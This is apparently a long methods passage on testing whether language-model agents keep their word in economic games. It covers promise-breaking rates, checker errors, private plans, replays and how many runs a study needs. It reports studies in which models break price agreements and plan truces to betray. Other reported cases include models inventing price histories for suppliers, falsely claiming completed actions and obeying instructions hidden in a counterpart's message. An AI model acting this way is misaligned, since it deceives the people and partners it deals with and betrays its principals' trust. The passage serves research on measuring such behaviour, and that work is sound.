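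Errors are harder to identify. A player may have misread the rules or made an arithmetic mistake, or the software may have misread the player's reply. Switching from the announced action to a dominated one suggests an error, because the player gains nothing by breaking its word.

If a user asks for a reminder tomorrow, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can promise one but can't send it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests of this kind. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 37.2% of their replies contained a promise that nothing could carry out. Another 8.7% falsely claimed that the model had already done something. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made one of these two mistakes in only 4.4% of its replies.

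Giving the open-weight models a short factual description of what the system could do between messages reduced their combined failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. Many of the empty promises therefore seem to have come from ignorance rather than a wish to deceive. When the models had a scheduling tool, they sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool. Those promises belong in a different category because the models could have kept them.

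Players in games also make promises and threats that they can't carry out. A player with 2 units left might promise to pay 4, or threaten to retaliate after the last round. A language model may also have no record of what it promised, if the software leaves its earlier messages out of the next prompt. Experimenters can find all of these cases from the rules and the prompts, without looking at the player's next move.

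### When another model does the checking

Researchers often use a second language model to find and judge claims, because reading thousands of messages by hand takes too long. Tang and colleagues had one model extract a chatbot's promises without telling it which tools the chatbot had, then used fixed rules to decide whether the chatbot could keep them. In a game, the extracting model should likewise not see the player's later move, because it may interpret a vague message based on that move.

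Tang and colleagues compared their checker with 400 labels by human annotators. The checker caught 92% of the failures the annotators had marked, but the annotators judged only 69% of the replies it flagged to be failures. It typically erred by treating a clarifying question or an honest refusal as an empty promise. If all such disagreements count as false alarms, the failure rate of 45.9% could be as low as 31.5%.

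False alarms distort the results most when broken promises are rare. Suppose a checker catches 92% of broken promises and wrongly flags 10% of kept ones. If players break 40% of their promises, the checker reports 43%, which is close. If they break 2%, it reports 12%. An experimenter who knows both error rates can recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

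Here this gives (0.1164 − 0.10) / (0.92 − 0.10) = 0.02.

A checker that misreads messages can bias comparisons between scripts and language models. A script's messages usually come from templates, which a checker can read without error. Suppose a script and a language model both break 2% of their promises, but misreadings add 10 percentage points to the model's rate. The script will appear to break 2% and the model 12%. Human annotators should therefore check a sample of messages from each kind of player.

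### Broken promises and uninformative words

Suppose a player announces cooperation in 90 of 100 rounds and cooperates in 60 of those 90, breaking a third of its promises to cooperate. In the other ten rounds it announces defection but cooperates in seven. It therefore cooperates 67% of the time after announcing cooperation and 70% of the time after announcing defection. A partner who ignores the announcements and always expects a 67% chance of cooperation will predict the player's moves about as well as one who listens.

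Other players could keep their promises at the same rate, or never keep them at all, and still give their partners useful information.

| | Cooperates after announcing cooperation | Cooperates after announcing defection | Announcements that don't match the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player in the example | 60 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 37% |
| Player that is honest about defecting | 60 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 30% |
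| Player that always does the opposite | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The second player, like the first, breaks a third of its promises to cooperate, but it always defects when it says it will. A partner who has worked out the third player's habit can predict its every move. To judge whether a player's announcements help predict its moves, the experimenter has to compare its moves after different announcements, which requires enough announcements of each kind. With only ten announcements of defection, the true rate of cooperation after them could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

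A scripted player that ignores its own announcements provides a baseline. Suppose it announces cooperation with probability a, and separately decides to cooperate with probability q. Its announcements will fail to match its moves at a rate of

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

With a = 0.9 and q = 0.67, as in the example, the baseline rate is 36.4%. The player in the example had a rate of 37%, so its record looks almost the same as that of a script whose words and moves are unrelated. A rate well below the baseline suggests that the player tends to do what it says, and a rate well above it suggests that the player tends to do the opposite.

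### Assigning the promise

Rates of promise-breaking are hard to compare when players choose their own announcements, because the players end up in different situations. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026) avoided this problem by assigning the announcements. The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games played once by groups of three to five. Each prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise the model's own payout, what the model had "publicly announced", and what the others had announced. The model then chose its move. The researchers asked each model five times in each situation and used its most common answer.

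On average, the models' moves differed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of situations. This does not necessarily indicate a high rate of deception, because a script that ignored its own announcements would average 66.7%. That figure assumes each possible announcement appears equally often, which is consistent with the counts of situations. Such a script would fail to match half the time in the three games with two actions and five sixths of the time in the three games with six.

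GPT-5-mini matched this baseline in every game and at every group size, breaking 50% of its assigned promises in the two-action games and 83% in the six-action games. Seven of the other models averaged between 54% and 68%. Only Qwen3-30B, at 29.4%, kept its assigned promises much more often than not. These results suggest that an assigned announcement had some influence on most of the models, and little or none on GPT-5-mini.

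In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games, players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the player who orders it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A player who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 and pays only a share of the extra 6, so the cheap dish is dominated. GPT-5-mini broke every promise to order cheap and kept every promise to order expensive, so it always ordered the expensive dish, which is the equilibrium move. With five diners, Llama 3.3 70B broke every promise to order expensive and only a fifth of its promises to order cheap, so it mostly ordered the cheap dish. The two models broke promises at similar overall rates, 50% for GPT-5-mini and 60% for Llama, even though they usually ordered different dishes.

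The researchers also sorted the broken promises by their effects, assuming that everyone else did as announced. When models could gain by breaking their word without harming the group, they did so in 72.9% of cases, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. When they could break their word in a way that helped neither themselves nor the group, they did so in 19.3% of cases. Many of these were probably errors, but some may have been gambles. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who promised to volunteer may refuse in the hope that someone else will, even though the others have said they won't.

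A judge model, GPT-5.1, also read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. This is consistent with models ignoring their own announcements. However, the models were asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have considered its announcement without mentioning it.

A model that breaks promises assigned to it may still keep promises it chooses itself, although the researchers argue that it would probably break those too. For example, a model that always orders the expensive dish breaks half of its promises if the experimenter assigns "expensive" only half the time, but it breaks none if it can choose to announce "expensive" itself.

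### Is a written plan evidence of intent?

In July 2026, Shi and colleagues, largely the same team, let the models write their own announcements. They had groups of five agents play ten rounds of the same six games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and then chose their moves in private. The table shows how often moves differed from announcements in the Diner's Dilemma when all five agents were copies of the same model. In this game, each agent earns 2 if everyone orders the expensive meal and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

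| | Mismatch, round 1 | Mismatch, round 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 92% | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 21% | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 98% | 2.99 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude both almost always played the equilibrium, which was to order expensive. GPT-5.2 kept announcing that it would order cheap, while Claude mostly stopped doing so after the first round, becoming more honest without changing what it ordered. Llama's announcements mismatched its orders as often as GPT-5.2's did, but Llama announced expensive and ordered cheap.

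In the game of contributing tokens to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude both became more honest, but their play changed in opposite directions. By the last round, both had cut the mismatches between their claims and their moves from nearly 100% to below 10%. Judging by their payoffs, GPT-5.2 was then contributing almost nothing, as in equilibrium, while Claude was contributing about 2 of its 5 tokens. The rate of promise-breaking is therefore a poor guide to whether a group has reached equilibrium.

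The private plans help separate planned lies from changes of mind. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama had already planned to break more than 96% of the promises they broke. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its promises but had planned only 4.5% of those breaches. A volunteer in that game earns 0, while everyone else earns 1 if somebody volunteers and loses 5 if nobody does. An agent that has promised to volunteer therefore does better to back out if it believes somebody else will volunteer. Some of the unplanned changes, which Shi and colleagues call impulsive, may have been sensible responses to later announcements.

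The paper's definition of a planned lie is also unclear in the games with six actions. Suppose an agent plans to contribute nothing, announces 5 tokens and then contributes 3. Under the definition in the text, this is not a planned lie because the agent did not follow its plan, but under the paper's formula it is. The two definitions agree in games with only two actions.

A plan written before the announcement is good evidence that the mismatch did not come from a late change of mind, but weaker evidence of intent. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The software then showed each agent its plan again before it announced and before it moved. An agent that only continued in line with the plan it was shown would produce the same record as one that had a hidden aim, and so would a script that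 wrote "announce cheap, order expensive" and then did both. Shi and colleagues describe the planning as self-reported.

Researchers could test whether the plan influences the agent's move by removing or rewriting it before the agent moves, as they could with the passages about fairness in the quantity game. They could also leave out the planning stage in some runs. If agents broke fewer promises in those runs, the request for a plan, which was meant to reveal lies, would have caused some of them.

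Shi and colleagues also used announcements to explain why Llama earned less than the other agents in mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a Llama agent that spoke first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, and they earned 2.62. The researchers attribute the gap to Llama trusting the others' promises to order the cheap meal.

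The figures fit this explanation poorly. The payoffs imply that the other four agents nearly always ordered expensive, and that Llama ordered cheap about 31% of the time with GPT and 52% with Claude. But the GPT agents falsely announced cheap 79% of the time, and the Claude agents only 14%, so Llama ordered cheap less often when the others promised to do so more often. Llama may still have followed announcements within each group, but the averages can't show this. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the others, so Llama did not always do worse.

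Assigned announcements are better for measuring how a promise affects a move, because every model faces the same situations. They also work with scripts that have no rule for speaking. Researchers can test whether agents choose to make promises they will break only if the agents write their own announcements.

### The vending-machine competition

In a competition reported in July 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run neighbouring vending machines for a simulated year. Each model was supposed to make as much money as possible. The models could email one another, and nobody told them what to promise or asked them to put their promises in a fixed form.

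Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how one price agreement collapsed. All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus matched the new price the next day, and Sol complained to the simulated management.

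A simple price-cutting script would have done much the same. If all customers buy from the cheapest machine and divide evenly when prices are equal, each machine charging $2.15 earns 65 cents from a third of the customers, or about 22 cents per customer on the street. A machine that charges $2.14 alone earns 64 cents from every customer. If the machines keep undercutting each other, the price falls to $1.51, where another cut would eliminate the profit. On any single day, then, a machine earns more by breaking the promise to charge $2.15 if the others keep it, although the threat of later price cuts could make the promise worth keeping.

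Dagens and Pogled.info's *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден* both report that Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol 2 and Kimi 1. Identifying the least reliable model also requires the number of agreements each one made, because breaking 11 out of 50 would be a better record than breaking 1 out of 1. The counts also depend on whether Opus broke the $2.15 agreement when it matched Sol's price, or whether Sol had already ended it.

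The number of runs in the competition is also uncertain. Pogled.info reports six, but it may have confused the competition with a separate test in which each model ran a vending machine without competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that each model had six runs in that solo test. It also lists Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as a solo average, whereas Dagens presents it as a result of the competition.

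Dagens also reports that Opus's reasoning logs contained plans to offer truces and break them immediately. If the logs came before the offers, they are better evidence of planned lies than the count of 11, but they share some weaknesses with the private plans in the ten-round games.

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four competitions between the three newer models. None colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A check limited to broken price agreements would have missed these deceptions.

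### Do moves follow the stated reasoning?

A model's reasoning is also a kind of claim about its next move. In the collective-risk game, several models correctly identified which option had the higher payoff but didn't change how they played. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) used simulated poker to look more closely at where such gaps arise, checking whether the model's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether its move matched that decision.

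When Wang compared each move with a separate line on which the model stated its decision, the two differed in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A first check had found mismatches of 26.4% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. It used a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and treated the last one as the model's decision. Most of those mismatches arose because the models often mentioned several options before choosing one, and the program frequently picked the wrong one.

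The low figures are not surprising, because the models wrote the decision and the move in the same reply. They could not learn anything new in between and had no reason to mislead anyone. Promises to other players are a much harder test of whether a model's moves match its claims.

To check the models' reasoning, Wang had them estimate their chance of winning the hand and the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in. Wang prompted them to fold if their chance of winning was lower than that share, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points higher, and otherwise call. In one case, Claude estimated a 42% chance of winning against a required share of 16.7% and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Claude called because it considered the hand "marginal".

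Claude's decision differed from the one the rule gives with simulated odds in 731 of 1,928 readable cases. Of the 653 differences that Wang could analyse fully, 38% involved a poor estimate of the chance of winning, 33% a misapplied rule, and 29% a close call. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied rules made up 8%.

When Claude misapplied the rule, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time. This is partly because raising is the boldest option, so any other choice is too cautious when the rule requires a raise. Calling with a weak hand may also be better poker than following the rule, which came from the prompt. When Wang told Claude to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so Claude was able to apply the rule in many of the cases it would otherwise have got wrong.

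## What can a single run, or a replay of one, show?

Some of the results in earlier sections come from dozens of games per condition and others from a few, while the vending-machine price agreement collapsed in a single game. How much we can conclude from one game depends on what would happen if the same players started it again. Researchers use the word "replay" for three ways of going back to a finished game, which they use to answer different questions.

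### Three kinds of replay

A log replay feeds the recorded moves back through the game's rules with no new model calls, so it still works after a company has withdrawn the model. It checks whether those moves lead to the reported outcome, which can expose a scoring error. It can't show whether the players would make the same moves again.

A re-run repeats the same set-up with new model calls. Several re-runs show how much the outcome varies from run to run.

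A counterfactual replay changes one player's moves and keeps everyone else's moves from the original game. It is meant to show what would have happened if that player had acted differently, but the result is reliable only if the others would not have reacted to the change.

Suppose two scripts that copy each other's last move play ten rounds of the stag hunt from the first section, and both open with stag. They hunt stag throughout and earn 40 each. If A's third move is changed to hare, a counterfactual replay that keeps B's recorded moves changes only that round. A earns 39 and B earns 36, so A appears to lose 1 unit. In a real game, B would copy the hare in round 4 while A copied B's stag, and they would choose different moves in every remaining round. Each would earn 20, so A would actually lose 20 units.

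The method is safer in the last round of a game with simultaneous moves, where nobody can react. Huynh and colleagues did this kind of calculation for Qwen's missing last payments, but they still call it "an arithmetic counterfactual, not a tested intervention".

If the other players could have reacted to a changed move, the experimenter can replay the log up to that move and then let everyone continue with new model calls. The experimenter needs several continuations with the change and several without it, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of the change.

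Scripted opponents make this much easier, because the experimenter can compute their reactions. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that negotiate refunds, rents and prices on a person's behalf. The other side's offers follow a fixed rule, and if the agent reveals the worst terms its client would accept, the other side offers exactly those terms. A careful rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence revealing the client's limit, the agent captured none. Because both sides follow rules, the whole drop is due to that sentence.

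For a language model, the same change gives only an estimate, because the model's replies can vary too. Liu tried it with two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. The models' share of the gain fell by 30 to 32 percentage points in the pairs of games where both versions ended in a deal and the original had not already revealed the limit.

### How closely can a replay reproduce a game?

Replay can work well for a script. Srivastava and Aqlan reran recorded game situations through the rules of the rule-based agent from the GLEE competition and got the same move in 139,071 of 139,072 cases. The exception was an acceptance that depended on a table of past results, which had since changed. The count excludes 77,401 moves in persuasion games where the agent randomises.

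They estimated that the agent's targets and limits were worth 274 to 330 rating points per bargaining game, but this estimate is less secure because it comes from counterfactual replays. They replayed 4,000 games from each of three periods with altered versions of the agent. Each opponent repeated its recorded offers and accepted any share of the pot above a fixed threshold, which the researchers estimated from that opponent's decisions.

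The replays could be compared with live play in one case. The version of the agent that always opened with an even split lost 188 points per game in the live competition but 356 to 379 in the replays, about twice as much. If the replays overstated the value of the targets and limits by the same factor, their true value would be around 140 to 165 points, although one comparison is not enough to establish a general correction.

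The problem grows as the altered agent moves further from the recorded games. A version that played only the equilibrium lost about 2,000 points in the replays overall, but only 418 to 678 in those where every opponent move came from the log. Once their recorded offers ran out, the simulated opponents made only tiny concessions, whereas real opponents might have kept conceding, and 30% to 34% of this version's games ended without a deal.

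Replaying every recorded action may not recreate the original situation. Liu and Lu (2026) studied this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using AppWorld, a test environment where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as a phone, email and a music service. They took all 71 failed runs from an older set made with OpenAI's GPT-4o and reran the recorded code without calling the model. They first used the original experimenters' declared settings, then also reset the random-number generator before every step. The table shows how many of the 71 runs they could reproduce, depending on what had to match.

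| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and final verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and final verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Final verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from harmless differences in the text of expired login tokens. A researcher who needs only the final verdict could use nearly all the replays. Restarting a language model partway through also requires the printed text to match, because any difference in it might change what the model does.

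Even when all three checks matched, two reconstructions of the same run could respond differently to the same later actions. In one case, their random-number generators were in different positions, so an identical password-reset request stored different data in each. In another, a program logged out and then tried to use an earlier login token, which the apps accepted in one reconstruction and refused in the other.

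Games can have hidden random state too. In the sustainability game, Bhandary and colleagues had the software randomize the order of attacks each turn. Suppose A has 9 weapons, B has 5 and C has 3, and in the same turn A attacks B while B attacks C. If A goes first, B loses all its weapons and can't beat C. If B goes first, it beats C and takes two of its industrial blocks. A log of the moves without the order of attacks therefore isn't enough to reproduce the game.

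### Why can the same prompt give different text?

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. At 0.7, the software sometimes picks a less likely token, and at zero it always picks the one with the highest score. A seed fixes the random numbers the software uses to pick. With a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, the text should be the same every time, as long as the scores are exactly the same.

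In practice, the scores can differ slightly because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs vast numbers of such additions. Servers usually process requests from several users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting errors are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, the errors can change which one scores higher, and every later token then depends on a different text.

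Liu observed that vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, does not reliably repeat its output under batching, even with a fixed seed. Liu also ran the whole test three times with different seeds, and the results varied more on some measures than on others. Qwen3.5 9B negotiated successfully without breaching its duties in 30%, 30% and 29% of scenarios. It obeyed an instruction hidden in the other side's message 57%, 46% and 47% of the time. This rate varied more partly because only a seventh of the scenarios contained such an instruction.

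Huynh and colleagues checked how often whole games repeated in the collective-risk game. They counted two games as the same only if the player in each of the six seats made the same ten moves in both. Ten games with identical settings produced an average of 6.6 distinct sets of moves at a temperature of 0.7, and 5.5 at zero. Setting the temperature to zero made the games only slightly more repeatable.

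These averages probably understate the variation in most of the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 2 in every round in almost every game, so its records would match even if the text of its replies differed. If its ten games always produced the same record, the other four models averaged about 8.0 distinct records at 0.7 and 6.6 at zero.

Temperature zero can also change the behavior being studied. Suppose a model hunts stag 60% of the time at its usual setting, and the choice comes down to a single token. Two copies then both hunt stag in 36% of games. At temperature zero, each copy picks the more likely option, so both hunt stag every time, barring rounding errors. This steadier result doesn't describe how the model behaves at its usual setting.

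### How one difference spreads

In a repeated game, each move becomes part of the history in every player's next prompt, so one changed move can lead to others. Six players make 60 moves in ten rounds. If each move had a 1% chance of differing from the original, independently of the rest, only 55% of re-runs would match the original throughout. At the same rate, an exact match would be extremely unlikely in the sustainability game, where twenty players can make decisions for 40 turns.

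The effect of the first difference depends on the rules and the players. Between the two copying hunters, a single choice of hare halves both players' earnings, but against a script that always hunts stag, it reduces earnings in only one round. In the collective-risk game, one missed payment can make a group that is exactly on schedule miss its target. If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, missing the target cuts the amount each of the other five players can expect to keep from 20 units to 2.

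### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a researcher runs a game once and it ends in extinction. The exact 95% confidence interval for the extinction rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is that low because a game with a 2.5% extinction rate would end in extinction in one run out of 40. If ten runs out of ten end in extinction, the interval runs from 69% to 100%.

Comparing two conditions takes more than one run of each. Bhandary and colleagues reported extinction in 40% of runs without announcements and 7% of runs with them. If those were the true rates and a researcher ran each condition once, there would be a 37% chance that only the run without announcements ended in extinction. There would be a 59% chance that both runs had the same outcome, and a 4% chance that only the run with announcements ended in extinction, which would wrongly suggest that announcements make extinction more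 likely.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs needed per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 40% and 7%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3051 / 0.1089, or about 22 runs per condition. An exact test, which is safer with so few runs, would need about 30. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Telling 40% from 30%, for example, takes about 353 per condition.

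The published percentages fit 6 extinctions in 15 runs without announcements and 4 in 60 with them. If those are the counts, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 1,000. In that case, announcements probably reduced extinction in this set-up, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

The earlier, exploratory part of the study had one run for each of 96 combinations of settings. Pooling the runs can reveal large effects, such as attacks nearly tripling when players could see their neighbours' holdings, but smaller groups of runs are less informative. With the largest starting stock, several players survived to the end in all eight runs where they could see these holdings and in five of the eight where they could not. If seeing the holdings made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance one time in five.

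Some of those 96 runs could also have shown how much identical games vary. When players can't make announcements, permission to lie and a record of past truthfulness are irrelevant, so the four combinations of these two settings should amount to four runs of the same set-up.

### Rounds are not separate runs

Ten runs of ten rounds give 100 rounds of data, but not 100 independent observations. Suppose the players choose stag in every round of five runs and hare in every round of the other five. Treating the rounds as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points around the 50% rate of stag hunting. The margin should be about 31 points, because there were only ten separate outcomes.

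If the rounds in a run are partly alike, with a correlation of r between any two of them, a run of m rounds is equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent observations. Ten rounds with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent observations.

The same applies to players who share a game, because they respond to one another. Huynh and colleagues therefore treated the game, not the seat or the round, as the unit of analysis.

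Separate games can also share random numbers. In the collective-risk study, the first game in every condition used the same number for the catastrophe lottery, the second game used another, and so on. All ten numbers were below 0.47, which made catastrophes too frequent. In the main set of self-play games, 143 missed the target and 96 of those ended in catastrophe, although the stated risks implied about 69. The players never saw the draws, so this did not affect their moves. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating each player's average payoff over the lottery instead of using the draws.

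### When one run of a script is enough

If every player is a deterministic script and the rules involve no chance, a single run shows what happens from one starting position, and repeating it gives the same result. Two stag hunt players that each copy the other's last move have four possible pairs of opening moves, so four runs describe their behaviour completely. A single run in which both open with stag would not show that they swap moves every round when their opening moves differ.

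Scripts need repeated runs if they randomise or if the game has random events. A group of five scripts and one language model also needs them if the model's replies can vary.

Other researchers can repeat a script's runs only if they know its full rule. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) re-ran an earlier study with new model calls. The original study had a rule-based player that improved a proposed deal by adjusting the most important issues first. The player's code was unavailable and its description did not adequately define importance, so Carrasco Pollo and colleagues had to build a substitute that takes the issues in random order.

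### More runs of one prompt don't cover other prompts

With enough runs, a researcher can measure precisely how often an outcome occurs with one prompt, but another prompt with the same meaning may give a very different frequency. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They had language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a strategic character who wanted to maximise its payoff. They described this persona in plain prose, in a bullet list and in a table, and ran each version 30 times.

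When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. Thirty runs are enough to estimate one format's average cooperation rate to within about 18 points at worst, so chance can't explain the gap. But a researcher who tested only the prose version would have missed the gap, even with thousands of runs.

The format also affected whether GPT-5.2 gave the best response to a scripted opponent. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player earns 3 per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so defecting is the best response. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more per round with the table than with the prose, which is the largest difference possible. It must therefore have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

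The bullet-list version earned 0.54 more than the prose version against this script, which means it defected about 27 percentage points more often. When each version played a copy of itself, their cooperation rates differed by 76 points. Ye and colleagues argue that small differences can compound through repeated interaction. These figures fit that account, since a copy can retaliate and the script never does. They don't prove it, because the model may have treated the two opponents differently starting in the first round.

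The effect also depended on the model. The same change of format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play had little effect on GPT-5.2.

Huynh and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt can change the result much more than re-running it. Grok 4.20 paid an average of 35.1 units across low and high risk with the basic prompt, 35.6 in a re-run, and 20.6 with one rewording that kept all the rules. Re-runs alone would have made the first figure look very reliable. The other four models paid about the same under both rewordings tested.

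An experimenter who wants a result that holds across wordings should therefore spread the runs over several of them. With P wordings chosen at random and R runs of each, the standard error of the average is

√(a²/P + b²/(PR))

Here a is the standard deviation between wordings and b the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. Extra runs of one wording reduce only the second term. Suppose both a and b are 30 percentage points, and the experimenter can do 60 runs.

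| Design | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 60 runs of one wording | 30.2 |
| 10 runs of each of six wordings | 12.8 |
| 1 run of each of 60 wordings | 5.5 |

The last design gives the most precise average, but it can't separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. Ten runs of each of six wordings are usually a better compromise, because they would also reveal a wording that produces very different results from the rest.

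### What one run is still good for

One run can show that an outcome is possible. For example, a single run in which two language models settle at the joint optimum of the quantity game refutes the claim that language models never leave the game's equilibrium. But it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

A single log can also show how an outcome came about. For example, if groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player keep missing the target, the log of one failed game might show that only Qwen's last payment was missing. The researcher can then count how often that happened in the other games.

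Reading individual logs is also one of the best ways to find mistakes in the set-up. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues re-ran a study that had six parties negotiate over a construction project and measured how often models leaked their private goals. The models were supposed to mark off their public answer from their private notes. When a model left out the markers, the software passed the private text to the other players, which accounted for most of the leaks in the re-runs. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that if the leading party failed to make a valid final proposal, the scoring program used its most recent valid one instead, which inflated the success rate.

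More runs with the same software would only have repeated these errors, which also limit what a single surprising run can prove. If a log shows a model's secret plan reaching its rivals, the model may have given the plan away, or the software may have mishandled a missing marker. Before treating one run as evidence of what a model can do, the experimenter should check the model's original reply and replay the log to make sure that the rules and the software worked as intended.
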